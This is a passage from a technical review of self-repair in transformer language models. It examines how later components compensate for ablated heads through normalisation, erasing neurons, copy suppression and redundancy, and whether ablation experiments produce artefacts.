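A model's capacity for repair can also change with training. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), researchers trained GPT-2 small further on the Mary-and-John task, and self-repair of head 9.9, one of its name movers, grew steadily until it shifted abruptly. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych, 2026) tracks the hydra effect through the training of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. Its score is the largest increase at any later layer after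 any earlier one is ablated. This score can detect a hydra effect, but it leaves out the layers that became less helpful, so it can be high even when there is little or no net repair.

Erasure, unlike takeover, should be visible without ablation, and it appears to be visible in many newer models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. If layers only added information, these vectors should be unrelated or point in similar directions. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's vector tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite). When the researchers altered a layer's contribution, the next layer adjusted its correction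 to match. The pattern was absent early in training and strengthened later.

These measurements are of whole vectors, so they don't show how much of the erasure affects the correct token's logit. Patrawala and colleagues also found no sign of adjacent-layer correction in GPT-2, the model family in which Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads, so it can't be the general explanation of self-repair.

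## How the network compensates, and why training produces redundancy

When Rushing and Nanda froze every attention head and MLP after the ablated head, part of the repair they had measured remained, though they had expected these components to do nearly all of it. The remaining repair came from the final normalisation, which researchers often treat as a technicality when they analyse circuits.

### Normalisation

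The effect is easiest to see when the ablated head is in the last layer and no other component can respond. Let r be the residual stream at the end of the intact model, so that the logit of the correct token is w·r/S. Ablation changes the head's output by some vector h, and this changes the normalisation factor from S to S′. The new logit is

new logit = (w·r + w·h) / S′

Direct effects use the original S, so w·r is S times the old logit, and w·h is S times the change in the head's direct effect, ΔDE. Substituting these and subtracting the old logit gives

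Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE

Suppose the old logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, the replacement contributes nothing and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 10 = 0.20 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.50, so normalisation repairs 0.19 of the loss. A 2% change in scale makes up for more than a third of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, which is 20 times the head's direct effect.

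This only works if the stream gets shorter (S′ < S). Rushing and Nanda suggest that it usually does because components often write in similar directions, especially when they agree on the next token. Removing one of them shortens the sum, and a replacement taken from unrelated text is unlikely to point the same way. They checked this for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was highest. The stream got shorter on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. In this model, the last layer's heads and MLP work in parallel, so normalisation is the only source of repair for those heads. Zero-ablating another last-layer head sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been supporting that token.

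Normalisation repairs the logit without restoring the head's function. A smaller S scales up every logit by the same factor, so each gap between tokens widens in proportion to its size. With a ratio of 1.02, a gap of 10 logits grows by 0.2, but the gap of 3.56 that GPT-2 small shows on the Mary-and-John task would grow by only 0.07.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers of several models. They treat this as a sign that the mechanism matters, not as a precise measurement. The estimate covers only the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect is highest, and they had to cap the share on each token between 0 and 100%. They point out that an average of 30% could mean that normalisation repairs more than the entire loss in 30% of cases. Elsewhere they describe the figure as a share of self-repair, which is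 a different quantity. If the network recovers half of a head's direct effect, 30% of the direct effect is 60% of the repair.

Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained much less, at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. But they altered only one or two neurons at a time, which probably changes the length of the stream much less than removing a whole head does.

### Neurons that erase less

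McGrath and colleagues had traced much of the compensation in later layers to MLPs that erased less after an ablation. Rushing and Nanda looked for the neurons responsible. In their example, an early component P adds x to a logit and a later component N responds by adding −0.7x. Setting P to zero also removes N's response, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

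This compensation requires N to respond to P. If an earlier component instead causes both contributions, removing P leaves N's −0.7x in place, and the logit falls by the full x.

In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before the last MLP and selected the tokens on which that MLP repaired the most. For each token, they found the neuron that contributed most to the repair. On most of these tokens, the neuron lowered the correct token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the ablation. The MLP as a whole usually raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have missed the neuron's negative effect.

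A few neurons do much of the repair. In a test on Llama-7B, for more than 40% of the selected tokens, the top neuron of the 11,008 in the last MLP made up for 10% of the ablated head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda suspect that about 40% of the layer's neurons change slightly, in both directions, and that these changes largely cancel out. The top neurons' contributions can therefore add up to more than the layer's total repair. Llama-7B was an exception in that only its top neuron was typically an erasing one, so its other neurons must have compensated differently.

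The neurons that compensate for a head also vary from prompt to prompt. For the Pythia-160M head, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda think different neurons may suppress different groups of related tokens. If so, a researcher adding this head's "backup" to a circuit would need a different set of neurons for each kind of prediction.

### Copy suppression

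Attention heads can erase too, and the best-understood example is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied what this head does on ordinary web text. They describe three steps, using the prompt "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier components predict a word that has already appeared, in this case "love".
2. The head detects this prediction and attends back to the earlier "love".
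3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The head's weights support this description. For 85% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten it suppresses most. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except suppressing tokens that the model was already predicting. This preserved 76.9% of the head's effect on the model's output probabilities, but only 45% when they measured absolute changes in the model's loss (its prediction error). Many other late heads scored above 50% on parts of the same test.

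Copy suppression leads to self-repair because it weakens when the prediction it opposes weakens. In the Mary-and-John task, the two negative heads have less to suppress once the name movers are gone. McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers and measured how much each later head's contribution to the logit difference rose. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total rise.

The backup heads produce the same overall result with the opposite wiring.

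| | When name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | After ablation of the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative heads | Attend to her name more | Lowers her logit | Attend less and suppress less |
| Backup heads | Attend to her name less | Raises her logit | Attend more and copy more |

To test whether both kinds of head respond to the prediction itself, McDougall and colleagues removed only the direction that raises Mary's logit from the name-mover output that the later heads received. Most backup heads contributed about as much as before, so they must respond mainly to something else in that output. The prediction explains only part of the negative heads' behaviour. The researchers don't know what the rest of the signal represents.

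Copy suppression has a plausible use in the intact model. Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads help GPT-2 small to hedge, since confident wrong answers are penalised heavily in training. Later results fit this idea, as removing head 10.7's direct contribution was enough to turn the model from overconfident to underconfident. McDougall and colleagues warn that the head may have formed for another reason, such as to counteract earlier heads that copy too readily. On either account, training could favour the head for what it does in the intact model, and self-repair would be a side effect.

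### Iterative inference

Copy suppression can't explain why the backup heads start copying names. Rushing and Nanda offer a more general explanation, which they call the iterative inference hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, many components reduce whatever error remains in the residual stream's current estimate of the final answer. In a typical circuit, by contrast, earlier components prepare information that specific later ones use.

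This would explain why backup heads take over when the name movers are gone, because there is then no signal that the name has already been moved. The unidentified part of the name movers' output could be this signal, but no one has shown that it is.

Some evidence comes from feeding a head's output back into its own input. If the output includes a "done" signal, the head should do less the second time. Rushing and Nanda found heads that behave this way, including one in GPT-2 medium whose direct effect fell further as they added back more of its output. But other heads did more when they received their own output, and some did a mixture of both. The hypothesis also fits the earlier finding that backup heads start moving names when they receive the stream that the name movers read. Researchers who decode the stream partway through a model also often find a rough version of the final prediction,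 as they should if each layer refines it.

Other evidence counts against the hypothesis. The S-inhibition heads in the Mary-and-John circuit steer the name movers' attention rather than improving a draft of the answer, and the hypothesis plays down this kind of dependence between layers. Self-repair also appears to be absent for previous token and induction heads. Rushing and Nanda suggest that such basic tasks may have dedicated heads, while more complex tasks may take too many resources to repeat in several layers. Given these exceptions, the hypothesis mainly covers jobs that a single head can do in one step, such as copying a name.

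### Redundancy without repair

Iterative inference requires that several heads can do the same job, while anti-erasure and copy suppression can occur without such redundancy. Researchers had evidence of this redundancy in transformers years before they described self-repair.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two 2019 studies of whether models need all their attention heads. Michel and colleagues switched off each of the 144 heads in BERT, an early language model, and found that most made little difference. Voita and colleagues used training to learn which heads a model could do without. In both studies, most heads were removable, although individual heads often had recognisable, specialised functions. *DDCL-INCRT* (2026) cites a later finding that large language models can lose up to half of their attention layers without performing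 worse.

An older result about image classifiers suggests one reason. In a residual network, as in a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total. In 2016, Veit and colleagues argued that residual networks behave like ensembles of shallower ones, a result that McGrath and colleagues connect to their own. A signal can pass through each block or go around it, so a network of three blocks has eight routes from input to output, and removing one block leaves four. Veit and colleagues found that the most important routes are short and that layers often don't depend on each other.

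A network like this can tolerate damage without any component changing what it does, but at least some compensation is more specific. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* compares removing a block with disturbances of the same size that are unrelated to what the block computed. The compensation depended on the block's content, not the size of the disturbance.

### Dropout and faster learning

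Dropout can't be the only reason for redundancy, even though a network that randomly loses parts during training has to learn to work without them. McGrath and colleagues found the hydra effect in a model trained without dropout, and McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in Pythia models, which were also trained without it. Copy suppression was weaker in those models than in GPT-2, so dropout may strengthen it. But the Pythia models, unlike GPT-2, also use separate matrices to encode input tokens and to score output tokens, so either difference could be the cause.

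McGrath and colleagues found the hydra effect puzzling because it protects a model against a kind of damage that never occurs in use, which seems a waste of parameters. They suggest that training itself sometimes causes such damage. If an update that improves one component occasionally breaks another, this would act as a "natural dropout", and the network would benefit from being able to tolerate it. They stress that this is only a conjecture. They also mention another proposed explanation, superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, but they tested neither idea.

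There is better evidence that redundancy can arise simply because several components learn the same thing at once. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs. Each input contained two images of handwritten characters with random labels, followed by a third image that matched one of them. The model had to find the match and copy its label, as an induction head does. Several of the eight heads in the second layer became strong induction heads, even though one can do the task and training used no dropout.

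The full model was 99.99% accurate. Singh and colleagues then compared removing a head with keeping only that head.

| Heads kept in the second layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All eight | 99.99% |
| All except the strongest | about 98% |
| Only the strongest | about 98% |

Removing any other single head made almost no difference, although several of them perform well when they are the only head left.

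All eight heads are in the same layer, so removing one can't change what the others compute. The model remains accurate because the remaining heads were already doing the same thing and their contributions add up, which is redundancy rather than self-repair. This could also help explain why induction heads in larger models seem not to be self-repaired. A model with several working in parallel can lose one without any later component having to compensate.

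Singh and colleagues also trained the model from the start once for each head in the second layer, with only that head active in the layer. Every version eventually learned the task almost perfectly, but later than the full model did. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest in the full model. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads may race to reduce the error, and that networks use spare capacity to learn faster.

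Redundancy speeds up learning, but that probably isn't why it forms. Training adjusts each weight to reduce the current error, not to make later learning faster. A simpler explanation is that training pushed every head that could help with the task toward doing it, and nothing later removed the surplus. This explains why parallel copies form in a small model, but not why later heads in larger models stay inactive until earlier ones are removed.

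### Does hierarchical data produce the hydra effect?

Rohweder and colleagues look for the cause in the training data. They argue that text has a hierarchy of hidden structure, and that this structure accounts for the hydra effect, induction heads and function vectors (internal vectors that summarise the task a prompt demonstrates). For the hydra effect, the argument has four steps:

1. A global hidden variable, for instance a document's topic, and local ones, for instance the subject of each paragraph, jointly determine the words. To predict the next word well, a model has to infer the topic from several separate parts of the text.
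2. Once the topic is fixed, these parts are independent of each other, so their evidence adds up: log P(topic | text) = log P(topic) + evidence from part 1 + evidence from part 2 + … − a constant.
3. If learning from one source of evidence hardly interferes with learning from another, different components come to specialise in different sources.
4. Removing one of these components leaves others that estimate the same topic. The correct token's logit therefore doesn't fall on average.

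The last step, their Theorem 4, predicts that removing such a component does no harm on average, or even helps. This is stronger than what researchers have observed, since measured repair is sometimes complete but usually only partial.

The proof has a gap that explains the mismatch. Let a be the output of the component to be removed, b the sum of all the others, and φ the function that turns the total into the correct token's logit. In one dimension, the proof expands φ around b:

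φ(b + a) = φ(b) + φ′(b)·a + ½·φ″(b)·a² + higher-order terms

Rohweder and colleagues assume that φ is concave in the relevant directions, meaning that each further contribution adds less than the one before. The term with φ″ is then zero or negative on average. If it were the only term left, removing a could not lower the average logit.

To reach this result, the proof also has to eliminate the term φ′(b)·a, which it does by assuming that a averages roughly zero once the topic and b are known. This assumption is not among those the paper lists, and it does not follow from concavity. It is also hard to accept, because a component that carries information about the topic would normally have different average outputs for different topics, and these can't all be zero. The paper's justification is that a is a residual contribution, the part that b doesn't already capture. That part may well average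 zero, but ablation removes all of a.

A small example shows why concavity isn't enough. Let φ(s) = s − s²/4, which is concave everywhere, and let a = b = 1.

| Components present | Total s | Logit φ(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.75 |
| Both | 2 | 1 |

Removing one component lowers the logit from 1 to 0.75. In the expansion, φ′(b)·a is 0.5 and the curvature term is −0.25, so the logit rises by 0.25 when a is added. Without the φ′(b)·a term, the expansion would wrongly predict that the logit falls by 0.25.

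The example does support the weaker conclusion that concavity can make the drop from removing a component smaller than expected. Each component alone gives 0.75, but removing one of the two causes a drop of only 0.25. This is much closer to the partial repair that researchers observe. But the remaining component does exactly what it did before. The drop is small because the two contributions overlap, not because a later layer has taken over, so the example doesn't show the hydra effect in the strict sense.

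The third step also has less support than Rohweder and colleagues suggest. It assumes that learning signals from every pair of sources are nearly unrelated. They tested this by comparing the signals for all pairs of heads and reported the lowest similarity. Their toy models have 48 heads, which make 1,128 pairs, and the lowest of that many values is likely to be near zero even if most are high.

### The evidence from synthetic data

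Even if the proof is wrong, the experiments could still correctly identify the cause. In the toy version, each sequence has 16 segments of eight tokens. One hidden variable governs the whole sequence, another governs each segment, and the last token of every segment depends on both. For comparison, Rohweder and colleagues generated "flat" data with the same segments but no variable for the whole sequence. They trained ten pairs of small transformers, with one model in each pair trained on the flat data and the other on the data with the whole-sequence variable.

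When the researchers ablated single heads, later layers compensated clearly in the hierarchical models and hardly at all in the flat ones. This difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. When they ablated whole layers, the difference was weaker and was not significant after the correction. They think that removing a whole layer disables several heads at once, and that the responses to these losses may partly cancel each other out.

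They then trained a model with 17 million parameters on artificial documents generated by a grammar, with sections, paragraphs and sentences, and another on sequences in which each token depends only on the few before it. The first model showed more compensation than OLMo-1B, which learned from natural language, and the second showed none. To save computing time, however, they measured only how each layer responded to the loss of the layer directly before it. The larger experiment therefore relies on ablating whole layers, which had given the weaker result in the toy models.

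Rohweder and colleagues conclude that hierarchy is necessary for these effects, but their flat data also lack long-range dependencies. In the flat toy data, earlier segments don't help to predict later ones, and in the larger experiment, only the last few tokens matter. A model trained on such data is unlikely to develop many components that gather information from far back, so it has fewer of them to lose and fewer that could compensate for a loss. Data with long-range dependencies but no hierarchy would be a better comparison.

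In the task Singh and colleagues studied, only the matching image comes with the right label, yet several induction heads learned to look it up. This redundancy also counts against any broader claim that redundancy needs several sources of evidence. Hierarchical data may well encourage models to infer the same thing in several ways, but models can become redundant without it.

### Recovery from corrupted inputs

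McGrath and colleagues' puzzle would be solved if self-repair helped a model in normal use. Real inputs contain typos and missing words, and a model that can work around a damaged prompt might use the same mechanism to work around a damaged attention head.

Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, studied how models recover from corrupted inputs. They trained small attention-only transformers on clean number sequences, such as 2, 4, 6, 8, and then tested them on sequences with some of the numbers corrupted. The main model had no corrupted sequences in its training data, but it was still right half of the time when 40% of the positions were corrupted. They also tested five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on questions with missing, replaced or misspelled words.

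To trace the recovery, Garg and Beck ran a corrupted sequence and restored the clean activations at individual positions. In the first layer of the main model, restoring a corrupted position had about 20 times the effect of restoring an intact one. By the fourth or fifth layer, restoring an intact position had the larger effect, and near the final layer almost all of the effect was at the position where the model makes its prediction. The language models showed a similar shift. The main model seems to recover by using information from the intact positions. It can do this because the input is redundant. In a sequence that rises by two, for example, a few intact neighbouring terms are enough to infer the rule.

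Garg and Beck also ablated half, three quarters or all of the heads in one layer while the main model processed corrupted sequences. The model's accuracy, averaged over layers, changed little. Recovery therefore doesn't usually depend on the heads of any one layer, although an average could hide a single layer that matters a lot. The result doesn't show whether other heads changed their output to compensate, because accuracy can survive an ablation without that, as it did in the induction experiment.

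Garg and Beck describe recovery from corrupted inputs as "related but distinct" from self-repair, and their results give no direct evidence that self-repair is useful in normal operation. In another experiment, they trained the main model further on sequences with half of the positions corrupted. The level of corruption at which it was still right half of the time rose from 40% to 90%, with almost no loss of accuracy on clean sequences. The same training could be used to look for evidence that self-repair is useful. If recovery and self-repair share a mechanism, it should also make later components compensate more when a head is ablated.

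## Whether self-repair is real or produced by the ablation

If self-repair has no known use in normal operation, it may happen only because experimenters damage the network. When they ablate the name movers in GPT-2 small, earlier heads still signal which name to avoid, but the name movers no longer write "Mary" to the residual stream. Ordinary sentences rarely if ever put the model in this state, so later components' responses to it may be poor evidence of what they normally do. The replacement value can also be abnormal. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from Neel Nanda of two neurons whose joint activations always lie on a circle. Mean ablation sets them to the circle's centre, a combination that never occurs on a real input.

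Researchers agree that models often keep much of their performance after an ablation, but disagree about what the later components are doing. If these components respond only when an ablation pushes activations outside their normal range, self-repair is an artefact of the experiment. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that later components respond to an ablation just as they respond to ordinary changes in their input. On this view, the compensation is real, but no special process repairs the network.

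### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues gave models a statement and asked whether it was true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it stated. In versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they found one or two neurons, the core, that account for much of the verdict. When they replaced the core's activation with its activation on the partner statement, the models' margin between the right and wrong answers shrank by 53% to 57%.

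They then placed every possible replacement on a single scale. Let a be a core neuron's activation on the current statement, and m the midpoint between a and its activation on the partner statement. Replacing the activation with v delivers the dose

λ = (v − m) / (a − m)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron's activation unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the neuron's activation on the partner statement. A dose of 0 removes the neuron's information about which of the two statements is the input. The table shows the formula's results for an invented neuron whose activation is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one, so m is 4.

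| Replacement on the true statement | v | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| Mean ablation, if the reference average is 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Midpoint | 4 | 0 |
| Activation from the false statement | 3 | −1 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −4 |

In this example, zero ablation reverses the neuron's signal instead of removing it, and makes it four times as strong as it is on the false statement. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average if the reference set is balanced. But when a neuron's activations on the two statements are almost equal, a − m is tiny, and the same average can give a very large dose. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 in either direction. Resample ablation from a balanced set of statements has a roughly equal chance of leaving the signal in place or reversing it.

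The problem also affects the name movers. Mean ablation moved head 9.6 outside the range between its two natural values on 40% of sentence pairs, compared with 8% for head 9.9. But each range comes from a single pair of sentences, so a value outside it may be normal on another sentence. The figures show that experimenters don't control the strength of their intervention, but not that it puts the model in an impossible state.

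### Counterweights

To see how later parts of the network respond, Ahmad and colleagues picked 81 units after the core, mostly single neurons, whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true", "wrong" and "fake". They varied the core's dose and measured how much each unit contributed to the right answer. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution was roughly a straight line:

contribution = b + γ·λ

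Here b is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information, and γ is how strongly the unit depends on the core. A unit with a negative γ is a counterweight, because it contributes more as the core's signal weakens. A unit with a positive γ is a relay, which passes the signal on. Of the 81 units, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays.

One neuron in Mistral's last layer has b = −0.39 and γ = −0.40. It lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model and by 0.39 when the core's signal is removed, and it has almost no effect when the signal is reversed. An experimenter who ablated the core would see this neuron's contribution rise by 0.40 and count the rise as self-repair, although the neuron follows the same rule in all three cases. This is the anti-erasure that Rushing and Nanda described, measured at several signal strengths instead of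 one.

The straight line matters because the contribution of a spare part that switches on in an emergency should instead stay flat until the core's signal falls below some level, and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The predictions explained between 65% and 91% of the variation, depending on the model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that slightly curved lines do better still, so the test supports a smooth response more than an exactly linear one.

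Two further results suggest that the network had this coupling before anyone intervened. The same units respond in the base models, before instruction tuning. The coupling is also partly visible in the weights, since units whose input weights align with the core's output tend to have steeper slopes (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). But this alignment doesn't predict whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay, and it correlates with the unit's importance in the intact model about as well as it does with the slope.

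The experiments don't establish how much of the self-repair counterweights explain, because Ahmad and colleagues count units but never compare their combined response with the total repair. The contribution of single units varies widely. With the core's signal fully reversed, one neuron in Gemma restored 17% of the lost margin on true statements and 25% on false ones, while the most responsive neuron in Qwen still pushed the output away from the right answer. They also chose the units for their vocabulary, on one task, and other components may behave differently. They say they can't rule out "genuine gating", in which a component has no coupling in the intact model and becomes active only after an ablation.

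Their data do support part of the worry about abnormal states. For 53 of the units, they could locate the dose at which each one switches between opposing and supporting the right answer. For 32 of these, the switch came only at doses beyond −1, where the core's signal was more strongly reversed than on the partner statement. A counterweight's opposition fades within the normal range, but many start to help only when the dose goes beyond that range.

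### The OR gate and the interaction term

The simplest spare part is one of the two heads in an OR gate, where ablating either head alone does no damage and ablating both eliminates the answer. The interaction term measures this discrepancy:

interaction = damage(A and B) − damage(A) − damage(B)

If losing the answer counts as a damage of 1, the interaction for the OR gate is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. If the heads contributed independently, it would be 0. If the answer needed both heads, either ablation alone would do a damage of 1, and the interaction would be 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Larger sets have an additional term for every group of three or more components, so measuring all the terms quickly becomes impossible.

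Gong and colleagues avoid this with a method called conditional co-ablation, which asks how much more a head matters once a chosen set of heads is gone. They prove that the change in the head's effect equals the sum of all its interactions with that set, so they don't have to measure each one. For the name movers, the method works as follows:

1. Ablate one other head in the intact model and measure how far the output probabilities move.
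2. Ablate the three name movers, then ablate the same head again and measure how far the output moves this time.
3. Subtract the first measurement from the second, and rank the heads by the result.

They had good reason to expect large interactions here, because removing the name movers and the backup heads together had caused 1.9 times the total damage from removing them separately.

The ranking recovered the known backup heads with an AUC of 0.941. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Among the scores that estimate each head's importance in the intact model, the best reached an AUC of 0.665. Because only 8 of the 141 candidates are backup heads, the AUC can be high even when several of the highest-ranked heads are not backups. Only four of the top eight were known backups.

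Importance scores miss the backup heads, but other measurements of the intact model find them. Ranking heads by how closely their activity tracks the name movers' gives an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by how much they attend to "Mary" gives 0.96. Gong and colleagues prove that importance scores can't distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant head, but the real backup heads aren't perfectly dormant. They attend to the right name before any ablation, which is hard to explain if the ablation creates their role.

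### Tests of the artefact explanation

The backup heads respond specifically to the loss of the name movers, not to any comparable damage. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in damage, size of output change, and depth. If comparable damage were enough to activate the backup heads, removing these sets should reveal them too, but conditional co-ablation with the sets found the backup heads with an AUC of only about 0.40, slightly worse than chance.

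This comparison favours the name movers somewhat, since Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads by removing the name movers. Gong and colleagues therefore also used only the intact model to define a set of dormant heads, which attend to the right name and can copy it but contribute little. Five heads qualified, three of them known backups, and conditional co-ablation found the five with an AUC of 0.983.

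The choice of replacement made little difference. The AUC for the known backups was 0.941 with zero ablation, 0.974 with mean ablation, 0.961 with resample ablation and 0.963 with random noise of a realistic size. These replacements distort the input to later components in different ways, so the result can't be due to a quirk of one of them. But all four produce a stream in which the name movers' contribution is missing and everything before it is normal, and no replacement can remove that mismatch. Changes in the normalisation steps, including the final one, don't explain the result either, because the backup heads kept about 80% of their growth when Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed.

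Freezing heads at their outputs from the intact model shows whether the model depends on how they respond to the ablation. After the name movers were removed, freezing the eight top-ranked heads lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 for the eight known backups and 0.27 for random heads, where results varied a lot. But the test isn't specific to backup heads. Freezing the eight heads picked by the best importance score lowered the margin by 1.36, although none of them was a known backup. The test shows that a set of heads helps preserve the answer by responding to the ablation, but it provides little evidence about what those heads normally do.

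### Dormant backups as counterweights

Gong and colleagues describe dormant heads that become active when others fail, while Ahmad and colleagues describe a coupling that was there all along. These sound like rival accounts, but the same head can fit both. In their proof about dormant backups, Gong and colleagues use a toy model that amounts to

output = q + (1 − q)·b

where q is 1 if the main heads are present and 0 if they are gone, and b is 1 if the backup is present. The model is an OR gate. The backup contributes (1 − q)·b, which is nothing while the main heads work and everything once they are gone. That contribution is also a straight line in q with a slope of −1, so this perfectly dormant backup is a counterweight. Whether it "switches on" or "was always coupled" is a choice between two descriptions of one equation.

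Gong and colleagues' own measurements are consistent with this account. The researchers weakened the name movers in steps of 25% and recorded the extra damage from ablating a backup head.

| Share of name-mover output removed | Extra damage per backup head |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The damage rises in almost equal steps, with no sign of a threshold. But this is an average over eight heads, so one head could still switch on abruptly.

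Results for individual heads also mostly agree. Ahmad and colleagues varied the outputs of heads 9.6 and 9.9, the two name movers in layer 9, between their values on pairs of sentences with the names exchanged. Seven of the ten later heads they tested followed the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights, including the third name mover. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) instead removed all three name movers, replacing their outputs with those from sentences about three unrelated people, and measured how much more ablating each later head then hurt performance.

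| Head | Role | Slope γ | Rise in cost of ablating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.89 | 1.52 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.13 | 0.60 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.08 | 0.26 |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.02 | 0.07 |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.02 | 0.02 or less |
| 10.6 | Backup | About 0 | 0.10 |
| 10.1 | Backup | About 0 | 0.02 or less |

The copy suppression head, 10.7, dominates both columns. Ablating it raises the intact model's score by 1.25 but lowers it by 0.27 once the name movers are gone. In Gong and colleagues' figures, removing the name movers took away 2.52 of direct contribution to the margin. The backup heads then contributed 1.11 more than before, and the combined contribution of all the remaining heads rose by 1.17, from −0.77 to 0.39. About half of the compensation among attention heads therefore came from heads that Wang and colleagues had not labelled as backups, and weaker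 copy suppression probably accounts for much of that half.

At the other extreme, heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10 contribute about the same whether or not the name movers are present. Head 9.0 is too early in the network to respond to all of them. These three are among the four backup heads that behave most like name movers, and they act as extra name movers with a modest effect.

Head 10.6 is the exception to the agreement. Its direct contribution also rose, from 0.07 to 0.21, when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, but the head barely responded when Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal. One possible reason is that exchanging the names changes which name the name movers write, but they still write a name. A head that responds to the absence of any name would not respond to the exchange. Rushing and Nanda's iterative inference hypothesis predicts such heads, and Ahmad and colleagues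 note that they do not measure signals shared by both prompts. Their method could therefore miss the heads that most resemble true spares.

So the two studies don't conflict about what happens in the network. Ahmad and colleagues weaken the case for an emergency mechanism, but they treat the compensation as the model's own computation, not a measurement error. Their claim that the compensation is always the release of a fixed coupling goes further than the evidence from GPT-2 small.

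### How the choice of prompt changes the result

Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that this coupling isn't fixed even for head 9.9, the strongest name mover. Replacing its output in a normal run lowered the score by only 0.29, while putting its normal output into a run on a sentence about three unrelated people raised the score by 2.58. They prove that the difference between the two effects, here 2.28, is an interaction between the head and the rest of the model. It would be zero if everything after the head were linear.

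A counterweight with the same slope in every context would reduce both numbers equally. The large gap means that the opposition to head 9.9 depends on what else the model is processing. Copy suppression probably explains part of the gap. Head 10.7 suppresses "Mary" by attending back to that name, so it can't do this in a sentence without the name. The straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found hold when only the core changes and the prompt stays the same.

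The interaction also grows with the distance between the original activation and its replacement. When the comparison prompt only swaps the two names, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by how much performance drops when each is removed gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how much performance each restores (a correlation of 0.92). When the comparison prompt uses unrelated names, the correlation falls to 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. An experimenter can therefore make a model look more or less redundant by choosing a different comparison prompt.

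After an ablation, some components make the damage worse instead of repairing it. Ablating the 26 heads of the Mary-and-John circuit lowered the score by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. Removing the other 118 heads lowered the score by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated, because those heads were then pushing the model towards the wrong name. A component's behaviour in a damaged network can therefore be a poor guide to its normal role.

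### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers studied the OR gate's problem long before anyone ablated an attention head. Mueller points out that ablation relies on the counterfactual theory of causation, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. By its basic test, event B depends on event A if B would not have happened without A. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and either rock alone would break it. If both rocks hit at once, the breaking is overdetermined, and by this test it depends on neither throw. If Suzy's rock arrives first, it preempts Billy's and clearly breaks the bottle, but the breaking still doesn't depend on her throw, because his rock would have broken the bottle a moment later.

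Mueller classifies backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption, because the first component's activity keeps the second from having an effect. In 2024 he knew of no clear case of overdetermination in a large language model. When several components promote the same answer, their effects usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. The parallel induction heads that Singh and colleagues found in small transformers come closer to overdetermination, because several of them could do the task almost perfectly alone.

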